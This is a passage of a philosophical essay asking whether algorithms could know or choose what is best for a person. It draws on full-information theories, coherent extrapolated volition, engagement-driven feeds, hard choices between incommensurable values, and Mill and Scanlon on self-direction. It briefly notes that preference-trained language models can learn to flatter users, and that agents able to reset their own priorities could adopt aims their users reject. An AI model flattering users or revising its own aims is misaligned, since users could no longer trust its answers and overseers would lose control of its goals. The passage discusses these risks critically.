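Taken literally, though, this gives odd results. Someone who wants to see a film has good reason to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of him would already know and so would have no desire to look. In *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Shemmer (2011) describes a labourer whose informed self has learned to enjoy proving theorems. That self would love a hard mathematical problem, but the labourer would get little benefit from one.

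The philosopher Peter Railton therefore made the informed self an adviser. He holds that what is good for a person is what she would want her actual self to want if she had full and vivid information about her actual situation and made no errors of reasoning. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang, 2025) retells Railton's example of Lonnie, who feels unwell and wants milk. Lonnie's informed self knows that clear liquids would help and milk would not, and so would want Lonnie to want clear liquids. Lonnie might also find this out himself if he happened to drink something clear and felt better.

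In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed something similar as a goal for an extremely advanced AI. He called it *coherent extrapolated volition* and described it as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* illustrates the idea with a friend who asks for orange juice from a fridge that has lemonade but no orange juice. Bringing her the lemonade means working out what she would want if she could see inside the fridge. Yudkowsky's version corrects a person's wishes to what she would want if she knew more facts, considered more arguments, and had more self-knowledge and self-control. For humanity as a whole, the AI would act only where most people's corrected wishes agreed, so it would keep everyone from being killed but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

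Railton was saying what a person's good is, so a single convincing counterexample would refute him. Yudkowsky was proposing a way for a machine to find out, which could be useful even if it sometimes failed. In outline, the machine would model how a person decides, separate her values from her beliefs, replace those beliefs with more accurate ones and run the decision again. This works in the bleach case because everyone can tell which part is the mistake. It is much harder when Ines drives to work, because her behaviour alone cannot show whether the drive is a mistake, and somebody has to decide what counts as a mistake before the machine can correct it.

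David Enoch has a more basic objection. He argues that correcting people's desires makes sense only if there is already a fact about what is good for them, and then their desires are not what makes things good. Similarly, changing a watch's battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, a flat battery couldn't make it wrong. Sobel answers with the example of an ice-cream tasting. To find out which flavour someone likes best, we let her clear her palate between spoonfuls. We do this to make sure she is responding to the ice cream and not to her toothpaste, and we needn't assume that one flavour is really the best. This answer seems good as long as information only corrects her picture of the options, but less convincing when the information would change her tastes.

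### Can the adviser give an answer?

Fifteen years earlier, Sobel (1994) had argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach was unworkable. One of his objections, as summarised by crazy88 and the co-author, is that there are too many advisers. Ines's outlook changes over time, so her informed self at 30 may disagree with her informed self at 60, and it would be arbitrary to pick one.

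Sobel also objects that people can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one life can make a person unable to judge another fairly. The adviser would therefore have to live each of Ines's possible lives in turn, forget it before starting the next, and get all the memories back at the end. But remembering a life as a nun after forty other lives may be nothing like having been a nun. The process might also drive the adviser mad. Finally, an adviser used to perfect knowledge might see Ines's ordinary life as she would see life after severe brain damage, and conclude that Ines would be better off dead.

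The LessWrong post offers a partial solution. A machine could simulate many versions of Ines, starting at different ages and developing along different paths, and let them vote and bargain like a parliament. They could then settle their disagreements without any of them losing her memory. It is less clear that this answers the objection about being better off dead. The members could also misjudge lives that none of them had lived, and somebody has to choose the members. If most of Ines's possible paths lead to madness, a random selection would give the mad a majority. An engineer who chose the members could largely determine the result, and Ines would have no way to check it.

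Connie Rosati doubts that Ines would care what such an adviser wanted. In a review of Rosati's 1995 article, Norlin (1995) gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends about their faults. Her adviser needs empathy to understand how much this hurts them, but the woman has none, so she may not care that the adviser wants her to be kinder. If what is good for a person must connect with something she cares about, then the adviser has not shown that kindness is good for *her*. Rosati also thinks the adviser could not compare very different lives. Trying liquorice ice cream doesn't change a person's tastes, but fully appreciating a life of sympathy or one of cheerful bluntness takes a particular kind of character. Someone who could fully appreciate both would have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that one could count only the information that the actual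 person is able to take in. This weaker requirement is sensible and closer to what a good doctor does, but it would leave some of the woman's mistakes uncorrected.

Velleman (1988) argued in *Brandt's Definition of Good* that showing someone the facts may leave her with different desires depending on whether they are put in words, numbers or pictures. A patient may want surgery after reading that 4% of operations lead to serious complications, but not after watching an equally accurate film of one such complication. The facts don't determine which presentation her informed self should see, so an algorithm that claimed to have calculated her informed preference would have made that choice for her.

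The adviser's motive also matters. Shemmer points out that a man may want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but this is evidence of the man's interests, not the neighbour's. An informed self whose goals have changed could be just as selfish towards the actual self. The theory could require the adviser to be benevolent, but benevolence means wanting what is good for someone, and the theory was supposed to explain what being good for someone is.

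These objections matter most for large choices between ways of living, which Harari expects people to hand over to algorithms. They still allow people to correct factual mistakes, such as a false belief about bleach.

### Choices that change the person who makes them

L. A. Paul developed the hardest case in her book *Transformative Experience* (2014). People usually make a big decision by imagining how each option would turn out and asking which they would prefer. Paul argues that this fails for some experiences, because nobody can know what they are like before having them, and because they change what a person cares about. She imagines someone with the chance to become a vampire. This person's friends who have become vampires all say it is wonderful, but becoming vampires is also what made them enthusiastic about blood. Paul's main example from ordinary life is having a first child.

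An algorithm might help with the first difficulty by learning from thousands of parents who were once like Ines and forecasting how she would feel, even if she could not imagine it. But suppose its forecasts were perfect and gave these invented ratings, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Who is judging | Life with a child | Life without |
|---|---|---|
| Ines today | 5 | 7 |
| Ines after ten years as a parent | 9 | 4 |
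| Ines after ten years without children | 4 | 8 |

Ines would now rather not have a child, but she will later be glad of the outcome whether she has one or not. Even an algorithm that knows all her preferences has no answer, because they don't settle whether it should follow her present preference or her later one. Following her present preference would ignore how she will feel when she has to live with the result. Following her later preference doesn't work either, because the choice determines what that preference will be.

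Parfit discusses a small version of this, in which he can go to a party or stay at home with *King Lear* and would not regret either. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. By that rule Ines should have the child, because she would prefer her life by five points as a parent and by only four without children. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, the philosopher Krister Bykvist goes further and argues that what counts is how someone feels about a life while she is leading it, not how she would have felt about a life she never led. That would leave a comparison of 9 with 8, which again favors having the child.

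Such rules give the algorithm something to calculate, but they would also let it improve Ines's life by making her easy to please. Under these rules, she ought to join a cult if doing so would make her rate her life at 10. Most people would want to know how the cult had produced that rating before counting it, and the ratings don't contain that information.

Paul suggests that a person can choose according to whether she wants to discover what the new life, and the new self, would be like. An algorithm could act on that wish if Ines had it, but could not derive it from her other preferences. The argument does not apply to options that are bad by the standards of every later self. If a job would wreck Ines's health and she would hate it before, during and afterwards, an algorithm could safely advise against it.

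### What clicks can't show

Few companies try to simulate what a person would choose if better informed. Most look at what people do and give them more of it. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare such a company to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host may conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping someone will take it away.

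Their mathematical model splits a user into an impulsive self, which reacts to whatever is on the screen, and a reflective self, which thinks ahead. If an item grips the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self can leave only when an item fails to grip. The average benefit of a visit to the reflective self, and the average number of items viewed, are

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

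items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Here v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, and W is what she could have gained by spending the time on something else. After each item, she still wants more with probability q, and the item grips her impulsive self with probability p. The first term in each formula covers the part of the visit she wanted. The second covers the time after she has had enough but is still scrolling, when she loses W on each item and gains nothing.

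The table shows what happens to a user for whom v is 2 and W is 1.

| Feed | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Still more gripping | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| As gripping as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Too gripping | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0 (she quits) | 0 |
| More interesting | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

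Two of these feeds keep her for ten items. One gives her a benefit of 10 and the other gives her nothing, but a company that sees only the length of her visits can't tell them apart. If the company can change only how gripping its feed is, it will keep raising p as long as visits get longer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed with the longest visits leaves the user with a benefit of zero, because a more gripping feed would make her quit. They assume that the company wants to make its users happy, but it mistakes what people do for what they want. An honest browser plug-in that ranked posts by the same data would make the same mistake.

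Gripping content isn't always bad. If the more gripping items are also more valuable, the benefit rises at first and falls only later. So a company can't just remove whatever people find hard to put down. It needs other evidence, such as whether users say afterwards that they were glad they had stayed, and even a small amount might help.

The model is very simple, and its most important assumption is about values. Kleinberg and colleagues choose to treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones. That seems right for crisps, but a reflective self can also be snobbish or puritanical. Someone who plans an evening of educational documentaries and watches a comedy instead may have had a better evening than the one they planned. We could not settle which self was right by collecting more data about the evening.

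### Copying mistakes or correcting them

An algorithm that follows people's preferences will therefore copy their mistakes, and a more accurate one will copy them more closely. Suppose the woman who always said she would rather be dead than paralysed is now unconscious with a spinal injury, and her doctors consult a program that predicts what she would choose. Blumenthal-Barby and colleagues expect that a "successful" program would repeat her wrong forecast. Courts usually put what the patient would have chosen above what others think is best for her, so her doctors might feel bound to follow the program's prediction, and her family would find it harder to argue that she might come to value her life.

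The program could instead correct her forecast using what other people with such injuries have said, and it might well be right. But it would be paternalistic to keep her alive against the only wishes she ever expressed, on the grounds that she had misjudged what she would want. She might also be one of those who would never have come to value such a life.

Telling the person the facts often avoids both. The man with the bleach needs only a warning, and a healthy woman writing instructions for her future care can read what people with spinal injuries say about their lives. If she still prefers to die, her doctors at least know that she knew this when she decided. The dilemma remains for people whom nobody can ask, and for people who hear the facts and still prefer what seems bad for them.

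AI developers now face this objection too. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026), co-written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, notes that developers commonly train language models on people's judgements of which answers are better, and that people may prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding. A model trained this way can learn to flatter. The paper argues that AI systems should support human flourishing as well as avoid harm, but warns that a system with hidden beliefs about the good life could push everyone towards the same few values in the name of kindness.

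Laukkonen and colleagues expect pleasure, satisfied desires, objective goods and good character to matter together, so they don't pick one theory of well-being. Unlike Yudkowsky, they do not assume that people's corrected wishes would converge. Their main proposal is that users should decide what the system aims at. Some might choose an assistant that just follows instructions, and others one that holds them to their long-term goals. If Ines has asked her assistant to help her cycle more, and she tells it to order a taxi on a wet morning, it could remind her of what she said. They call this consented guidance, as opposed to guidance towards goals somebody else has set for her.

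This is a good answer to the problem of the crisps, where a person has two conflicting preferences and can say in advance which one she wants to win. Even there, it leaves open what the assistant should do if she insists on the taxi. Laukkonen and colleagues leave two questions for further research: when a system may resist what a user says she wants, and what should happen if its view of her long-term good is the opposite of hers.

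Consent helps less with the other mistakes. People who have learned to want little may set their assistants very modest goals. Ines can authorise an assistant to follow her present values, but she would also be deciding for the parent she may become, who might disagree. The unconscious woman never chose between a program that repeats her old opinion and one that corrects it, so somebody else must choose for her.

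## The objection that some values cannot be measured

Even an algorithm that knew Ines's informed preferences perfectly might be unable to determine which of two jobs is better for her, because neither may be better. Many philosophers think people often face such choices, because the values involved cannot be measured on a common scale.

### Unmeasured, badly measured or unmeasurable

People who say "you can't measure that" may mean only that nobody has measured it yet. Ines doesn't know how much street noise would disturb her in a new flat, but a few nights there with a sleep tracker would give her a good idea.

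Or they may mean that the usual measurement is a poor stand-in for what matters. Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium* describes an example Ruth Chang gave in a 2025 talk. An employer who wants the best candidate uses an algorithm that looks for CVs like those of its current staff. The algorithm may mark applicants down simply because they come from a different social group. A sample of each applicant's work would probably be a better guide.

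Harari can answer the first two complaints by pointing out that data and measurements improve. He cannot answer the third this way, because if some values are *incommensurable*, meaning that they have no common scale, better data would not give them one.

The lack of a common unit doesn't always make a choice difficult. Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, points out that no unit measures how much an apple pie and a lifetime achievement each add to a person's well-being, but the achievement plainly adds more. An algorithm that only has to choose needs just a ranking, and any scores will do as long as better options get higher ones. So the objector has to show that sometimes even a ranking is impossible.

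Chang calls such cases *hard choices*. Each option is better in some ways, and neither seems at least as good as the other overall. Some philosophers call such options incommensurable (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Incommensurable Values*). Hard choices needn't be important. Choosing between Italy and Ethiopia for a holiday, for example, may be hard. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) notes that marrying the person one loves is a big decision but not necessarily a hard one.

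### A raise of $500

Kozlovski makes the case with his example of the accountant and the musician. Suppose Ines can choose the security of accounting (A) or the artistic pleasure of music (M), and thinks neither is better overall. The accounting firm then offers her another $500 a year. The improved job (A+) is obviously better than the original one, but the extra money doesn't make it better than music. She has made three judgements:

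1. Neither A nor M is better than the other.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than M.

Now suppose an algorithm gives each job a score, s, and a higher score means a better job. Judgement 1 rules out s(A) > s(M) and also s(A) < s(M), so the two scores must be equal. By judgement 2, s(A+) is greater than s(A). Together these give

s(A+) > s(A) = s(M)

The improved accounting job therefore scores higher than music and must be better, which contradicts judgement 3. No set of scores avoids this contradiction, however much the algorithm knows about Ines. The same reasoning shows that she doesn't regard A and M as equally good. If she did, she would regard any improvement to one as making it better than the other. Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*, and versions of it go back to the 1950s.

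An engineer might try a looser rule that counts one job as better only if it scores higher by more than a set margin. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses a similar rule to model people who can't tell close options apart. With a margin of 1, the scores could be 4.4 for A, 5 for M and 5.6 for A+, which fits all three judgements. But to count as an improvement, a second raise of $500 would also have to add more than 1, taking the accounting job above 6.6 and making it better than music. So the looser rule also fails if Ines thinks that even a $1,000 raise wouldn't make accounting the better job.

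*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites two experimental studies as evidence that people have *incomplete preferences*, meaning that they neither prefer one of two options nor regard them as equally good. The studies don't show that these judgements are correct, and the people making them might be missing something.

### Is there a hidden answer?

Perhaps Ines doesn't know enough. Music may be slightly better or slightly worse for her, but her margin of error is wider than $500. The philosopher Paul Forrester has defended this kind of explanation. It would help Harari most, because an algorithm with more data might find the answer she had missed.

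Chang replies with an example in which the chooser is the authority. A diner tastes lemon sorbet and apple pie and finds neither tastier. The diner then adds whipped cream to the pie, which definitely improves it, and still finds neither tastier. The diner doesn't need more information, because the only question is how the desserts taste to her now.

A critic could say that pie is harder to compare with sorbet than with another pie, so her margin of error could be wider. But then one dessert would have to taste better to her without her being able to notice it while eating both, and it is hard to see what would make that true. Careers are a less clear case, because Ines really doesn't know how thirty years as a musician would turn out. An algorithm could reduce that ignorance and still leave her with a hard choice.

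John Broome thinks the trouble is vagueness. Some men are clearly bald and some clearly aren't, but for others there is no fact of the matter, and counting their hairs wouldn't help. "Better" may have borderline cases too, so that it is neither true nor false that accounting is better for Ines than music. Broome argues that vagueness and incommensurability can't exist together, and vagueness clearly exists. His argument depends on a technical principle, and several philosophers have found counterexamples to it. A simpler argument for his view is that vague words are already familiar, so we don't need a more mysterious explanation.

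Chang objects in *Human in the Loop!* that people may settle a vague case by making the word more precise in any way they like, but that hard choices call for more. For example, a barber who has to decide who gets the discount for bald customers can draw the line wherever he wants. She is right that Ines shouldn't choose her career by redefining "better", but Broome can agree, since a question can be vague and still matter a great deal.

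The dispute matters less for the algorithm than for philosophers. If Broome is right, there is no fact about which job is best for Ines, and more data won't create one. A program that ranked one job first would still give her a false impression of precision. There would be an answer for it to discover only if the choice were hard because of ignorance.

### Parity and commitment

Chang's own explanation is that the options are *on a par*, which she counts as a fourth way for two things to compare, besides better, worse and equally good. She thinks people find this puzzling because they imagine that values, like weights, can differ only in amount. But two desserts differ in the kind of pleasure they give as well as the amount, and they can differ in this way without either being better.

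Chang argues that such options are comparable, using the example of creativity in Mozart and Michelangelo. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone plainly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor. Chang thinks one small difference in creativity can't make two comparable artists incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. The argument deserves some suspicion, because similar reasoning would prove that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald.

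In Chang's view, how two options compare determines what a rational person may do.

| How the options compare | What a rational person may do |
|---|---|
| One is better | Choose it |
| They are equally good | Toss a coin |
| They are on a par | Commit to one, or drift into one |
| They are incomparable | Nothing, since reason gives no guidance and any selection is arbitrary |

People commit to an option when they put themselves behind some feature of it, which gives them a new reason to choose it. In the Oxford talk that Cheng describes, Chang said that a woman who commits to Harry makes him the best person for her to spend her life with. If she drifts into life with Harry without committing to him, he is still only on a par with Tom and Dick. Kozlovski compares people making an ordinary choice to detectives looking for the answer, and people making a hard choice to authors writing it.

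Chang gives commitment a role only where other reasons don't settle the choice, so nobody could make a miserable job the best one just by committing to it. She also denies that a machine could commit on someone's behalf. It may predict what Ines would commit to, but Ines has to make the commitment herself. Suppose her assistant predicts that she will devote herself to music and starts turning down well-paid accounting work for her. If she has only drifted into music, the assistant is acting on a priority she doesn't have.

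This is a good reason not to treat a predicted commitment as a real one, but it doesn't show that Ines must choose a job herself before she can commit to it. She might take the job an algorithm picked and then make her own commitment to it, just as couples in arranged marriages can come to be devoted to each other.

### Two mistakes in the design of AI

Chang thinks AI developers make two mistakes about values. One is to assume that a system can pursue a value through a stand-in across a wide range of circumstances. She believes this is bound to fail, so she sees stand-ins as a problem in principle too. She would like developers to build small systems, each for one kind of decision, that work mostly with value judgements themselves. A hiring system might start from the judgement that an applicant is reliable instead of from which school the applicant attended. But somebody has to supply that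 judgement, and a prejudiced manager's opinion could be a worse guide than a work sample. Chang is right to distrust a stand-in that developers use everywhere, but it may work well enough in a narrow setting where someone regularly checks the results.

The other mistake is to assume that two options must be equally good if neither is better. They can instead be on a par, which means they are comparable but neither is better and they are not equally good. Developers often give each aim a weight and adjust the weights until the results seem acceptable. The system then ranks one option first even when the two are on a par.

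In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer for the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell suggested to Chang that relying on AI would do harm only in hard cases. Chang compared the AI to well-meaning parents who decide for their child what to study, whom to marry and where to live. None of these choices has to be bad, but a child who always obeys becomes the person the parents wanted.

The effect on a whole society may be more worrying. Suppose a million people choose between jobs like Ines's, and half of them would pick music if left alone. An assistant that gave security slightly more weight than artistic pleasure could send all million into accounting. There would be half a million fewer musicians, even though nobody would have a worse job than the one they would have chosen alone.

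Goodman concludes that there are hard limits on what AI can decide. He argues that developers train a machine-learning system by measuring its success with a single number, and that people's values can't always be expressed as one. He is largely right about training, but his conclusion goes too far. A language model trained to get high marks for its answers can still say that neither of two jobs is better, if that answer is marked highly.

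### Telling a hard choice from an easy one

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2026) finds two problems for AI agents. The *identification problem* is that they can't tell when a choice is hard. The *resolution problem* is that, even if they could tell, they could only settle it arbitrarily.

Software designed to meet several goals often combines them into one score. A self-driving car's planning program may score each path on safety, comfort, progress and energy use, weight those scores, and take the path with the best total. Engineers choose the weights by testing the car in different situations. Once the weights set how much comfort is worth a given amount of safety, the program can rank any two paths or score them as equal, and it never classifies a choice as hard.

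*Pareto optimisation* compares options without assigning weights. It discards any option if another is better in some respect and at least as good in every other. Researchers used it to compare hundreds of policies for distributing donated livers. Sending livers further gives the sickest patients a better chance wherever they live, but it adds transport time, risk and cost. The researchers eliminated the policies that failed this test and left policymakers to choose among the others.

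This is a sensible division of labour, but it doesn't identify hard choices. Suppose a second accounting job pays $100,000 more than the first and leaves Ines one hour less a year for music. Pareto optimisation would keep both jobs, although the choice is easy. It would also keep two different jobs that she considered exactly equal. Measuring a system's uncertainty doesn't help either, since the system may be evenly split when the options are tied or when it lacks information.

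Language models can describe a choice as hard, but Wang argues that they only play the part of someone deciding and don't weigh the options for themselves. For Ines, it matters more whether her assistant stops and asks her at the right moments. Wang doubts that developers could train it to do so reliably, because records of people's choices rarely separate hard choices from ties, and few people could label the difference correctly. But people don't need to know the word "incommensurable" to help researchers tell the two apart. Researchers could ask them to choose between two jobs, then add $500 to one and ask again.

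Developers do need something better than the usual comparisons of two answers, which often don't let people say that neither is better. Benavoli and colleagues consider someone who cares about two things and weighs them a little differently each time. If developers force her to choose between options she can't rank, she may pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday. The researchers prove that her choices will then appear irrational. This bears on Harari's claim that people choose badly, because some apparent inconsistency may come from hard choices rather than mistakes.

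### Several scores instead of one

Wang also sketches a solution to the identification problem, drawing on the philosophers Alan Hájek and Wlodek Rabinowicz. They compare a person facing a hard choice to a jury whose members weigh the same considerations in slightly different but reasonable ways. Similarly, an algorithm could hold a set of scoring functions and rank one option above another only if every function scored the first option higher.

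Suppose Ines could reasonably give financial security between 40% and 60% of the weight, and artistic pleasure the rest. The points below are invented, and each $500 a year is worth 0.1 points of security. We only need to check 40% and 60%, because each score changes steadily between them.

| Job | Security | Pleasure | Score with security at 40% | Score with security at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
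| Accountant | 6 | 3 | 4.20 | 4.80 |
| Accountant with $500 more | 6.1 | 3 | 4.24 | 4.86 |
| Musician | 2 | 7 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Accountant, ten hours a week | 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 6.00 |

The raise improves the accounting job on both weightings, but the job still beats music on only one of them. No single score could represent these judgements. The ten-hour job, which Kozlovski gives as a clear case, wins on both weightings, so the algorithm can put it first.

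Sets of scores can also help with a puzzle from the philosopher Caspar Hare. Suppose a coin toss will decide Ines's job. Under one arrangement, she becomes an accountant on heads and a musician on tails, and gets an extra $500 either way. Under the other, the jobs are swapped and she gets no extra money. However the coin lands, neither arrangement gives her a better job than the other. Yet it seems foolish to refuse the $500, and Hare thinks she should take it. Both weightings support this view, because each gives the first arrangement a higher average score.

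But somebody has to choose the range of weights. With the range in the table, the algorithm will rank the accounting job above music only if the accounting salary rises by more than $10,000. If the range started at 45%, a raise of about $4,400 would be enough. Ines could help set the range by answering questions about possible raises, but she may not have an exact figure at which the choice stops being hard. So the set of scores doesn't remove the vagueness, and the range gives it exact boundaries that her preferences may not have. The table also assumes that artistic pleasure can be measured in points, which someone with strong views about incommensurability would deny.

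Wang offers the idea as a concept and hasn't tested whether it would work in practice. Still, it counters the claim that a computer must apply one fixed exchange rate to all values.

### Whose preference would it be?

A system that has found a hard choice could try to resolve it. Wang's example is a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre who had to choose between fighting the Nazis with the Free French and staying with his elderly mother. To *resolve* the choice, in Wang's sense, he had to think again about what mattered to him and come to prefer one option, without learning any new facts. Tossing a coin would not have resolved it, because he would still have had no preference.

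Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI agent revise its aims in this way. Some programs change their own scoring rules, but they use methods that people designed for human purposes. Removing that limit might also be dangerous, since an agent that can reset its own priorities could adopt ones its users would reject.

An AI delegate faces a simpler difficulty. If Ines's assistant thought hard about the two jobs and came to care more about music, it would have settled its own priorities, not hers. Being able to resolve hard choices wouldn't entitle it to resolve this one. It needs to find out what Ines comes to prefer, and she may not have a preference until someone asks her.

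### A test with apples and oranges

Allan McCay's article "Apples and oranges: AI's incommensurability problem", published in *AI & Society* in 2025, argues that these difficulties could slow the automation of work such as law, where people have to trade justice against efficiency. In *Apples, Oranges, and AGI*, his summary of the article, McCay adds that a system that excelled at other tasks but failed at these would be only "super-ish", not superintelligent. He suggests a sort of Turing test for incommensurability. (In Turing's original test, a machine passes if a judge can't tell its written answers from a person's.) In a 2026 follow-up, *An incommensurability benchmark?*, he asks readers what a good test would look like.

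A system could pass a test of resemblance by copying how people talk about difficult decisions, so it would be more informative to vary the choices. If the system treats neither of two jobs as better, the tester could add $500 to the pay for one and see whether the system changes its answer. If it doesn't, the tester could try $50,000. The test should also include easy choices and exactly equal options, because a system that called every choice hard would be useless. The tester should ask what further information would settle each choice, to find out whether the system mistakes hard choices for ones where it only lacks information. Passing would show that the system can recognise hard choices, but not that it should make them.

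One reader replied to McCay that taking incommensurability seriously would paralyse people, because almost any action has some chance of trading one incommensurable value against another. But on Chang's view, not every trade-off makes a choice hard, and the ten-hour job is better than music even though it offers less artistic pleasure. The same reader argued that people should act as if the options were comparable, since they might be. Even if Ines assumed this, she would need some evidence about which job was better, and in a hard choice her evidence doesn't favour either.

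### When the system hands the choice back

Chang leads an Oxford project trying to build systems that do this. According to Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model*, a hiring tool would flag candidates who are on a par and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most, and the answer would also shape the tool's later decisions. The team is also developing an app for personal choices. The user would describe the options, and the app would assess whether the choice is hard, go through the values at stake and invite the user to make a commitment. The project is small, with one year of funding and simplified "toy" models.

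Such an app could help Ines a great deal without choosing for her. It could discard the bad jobs, correct her beliefs about what musicians earn and show her what she would give up either way. She might still drift into whichever job appeared first on the screen, because an app can only invite people to commit. Chang says drifting "would be a shame" but doesn't think it irrational.

Handing choices back to people also takes time. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that a system left with several options it can't rule out must rely on hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person each time, and that asking isn't practical on a large scale. Wang gives the example of a self-driving car, which might meet many hard choices on one journey and would be dangerous if it kept passing them to the driver. An unconscious patient can't choose for herself, and if two treatments are on a par for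 her, her doctors have no better way of finding the right one than a machine does.

People choose without a common scale all the time, so perhaps a machine can too. The philosopher Joseph Raz holds that a choice is justified if the option is no worse than the others. By that rule, an algorithm could pick either job for Ines without making a mistake.

Under the rule, Ines could justify every choice in a series and still end up much worse off. She might swap accounting for music, then music for an accounting job that pays slightly less than her first one, and so on. Broome answers that choosing music over the first accounting job also counts as choosing it over any worse accounting job, unless she disowns her earlier decision. A machine could follow Broome's condition by keeping a record of what it had already turned down.

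Chang rejects Raz's view and thinks the way the options compare never makes it acceptable to settle a hard choice by flipping a coin. Wang's position is more plausible, because a coin is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona for a holiday but seems wrong for Sartre's student. In small matters, parity is even a reason to let the algorithm pick, since Ines saves time and doesn't miss a better option.

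Ines's career is different. If accounting and music are on a par, neither is the better job, so the algorithm can't miss the better one. Someone who still thinks she should choose has to explain why it matters that she makes the choice herself.

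## The objection that people should decide for themselves

Suppose an algorithm knew exactly how every option would turn out for Ines and which one she would prefer after careful thought. Suppose too that it worked only for her and never made a mistake. Many people would still object if it chose her career. They reject the first premise of Harari's argument, that people have authority over their own choices only because they know best what they want.

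### Mill on choosing and copying

The classic defence of this view is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill thought his contemporaries followed custom rather than choosing how to live, and he gave three reasons not to do something merely because others do it. Their experience may be too narrow, or they may have misread it. Their conclusions may be sound but unsuitable for an unusual person. And someone who blindly follows a custom, even a good one that suits him, does nothing to develop his abilities.

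A perfect algorithm would remove the first two worries, because its advice would be based on the right lessons from vast experience and fitted to Ines, but the third would remain. Mill holds that judgement, perception and even moral preference "are exercised only in making a choice". People who plan their own lives have to observe, look ahead, gather information, weigh it up and stick to their decision, while those who let the world plan for them need only an "ape-like" capacity to imitate. Mill admits that the world might guide them along a good path and keep them out of harm's way, but he thinks it also matters what sort of people they become.

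Ines can get this exercise without deciding everything herself. If her phone picks her route and her groceries, she may have more time to think about her career, which would demand much more judgement. So Mill's argument applies mainly to handing over demanding decisions, or nearly all decisions. It isn't an argument against taking advice. He says that people should give custom some deference, because it is evidence of what others have learned, and that each person should interpret the evidence in his own way. An algorithm that told Ines what had happened to thousands of musicians would give her more evidence to interpret.

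Mill treats this kind of self-direction as one of the elements of well-being. If he is right, an algorithm that knew what was best for Ines would sometimes let her choose a job even though she would choose a slightly worse one. Suppose we could score lives in points. The algorithm's choice would give her a life worth 80. Her own choice would give her one worth 76, plus 6 for making the choice herself, so she would do better by choosing. But if the algorithm's job were worth 90, she would do better by letting it choose. Self-direction can therefore be good for people and still be outweighed by a large enough improvement in results. Even then, Mill would not let anyone force the better job on her, because he thinks adults should be free to act on their own judgement, at their own risk, in matters that concern only themselves.

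### What a choice is worth

T. M. Scanlon's *The Significance of Choice* (1986) gives several reasons why people want an outcome to depend on what they choose from a set of options. A perfect predictor would address only one of those reasons.

When Scanlon orders in a restaurant, he mostly wants food he will enjoy, and choosing for himself is a good way to get it. He calls this the *instrumental* or *predictive* value of choice. Choice has less of this value if he is drunk, knows nothing about the cuisine or wants to impress his companions with his French. Its value also depends on what other methods are available. In an exotic restaurant, he may eat better if his more sophisticated friends order for him.

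He also wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself. If the aim were only to get something she would like, she should choose it. But a present he has chosen reflects his feelings for her and his thoughts about the occasion, which gives it *demonstrative* value. He wants to furnish his own flat and write his own lectures for similar reasons, although a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better. He feels this even more strongly about choosing his career and how to live.

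Finally, choice has *symbolic* value where people expect competent adults to decide for themselves. Scanlon might order his own dinner, even if it turned out worse, to avoid publicly admitting that he knows little about food.

The instrumental value of choosing for yourself depends on how well the alternatives would get you what you want. With a perfect predictor available, Ines's own choice would no longer be a better way to get what she wants. Harari's argument is about this kind of value, and it succeeds here.

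The predictor could not supply the demonstrative value. Suppose a man's assistant correctly predicts which scarf he would have picked for his wife, and orders it. She gets the same scarf, but he hasn't spent an afternoon thinking about her. Similarly, a predictor could tell which job Ines would commit to in a hard choice, but could not make the commitment for her. Demonstrative value can also be negative. Scanlon might prefer not to decide whether a friend or a stranger gets a job, because he doesn't want the result to reflect how he weighed merit against loyalty. He might then be glad to have an algorithm decide.

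Whether people would lose the symbolic value of choosing for themselves depends on who has to use the predictor. Nobody thinks less of an accountant for using a calculator, and letting an algorithm pick your pension wouldn't be embarrassing if everyone did it. But if a court required only people with a record of bad decisions to use one, it would publicly declare them less competent than other people.

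Scanlon uses these values to explain when a law may restrict people's choices for their own good. Such a law is likely to seem justified when the choice often leads to very serious loss, people choose badly in the circumstances, the choice has little demonstrative value, and the mistake is so common that the law does not brand any group as inferior. A bank's algorithm that holds up payments to suspected fraudsters could pass this test. The customer may lose her savings, the fraudster has deceived her, she expresses nothing important by paying him, and almost anyone can fall for a convincing fraud. An algorithm that assigned careers would fail the test, because people express much of themselves through their work.

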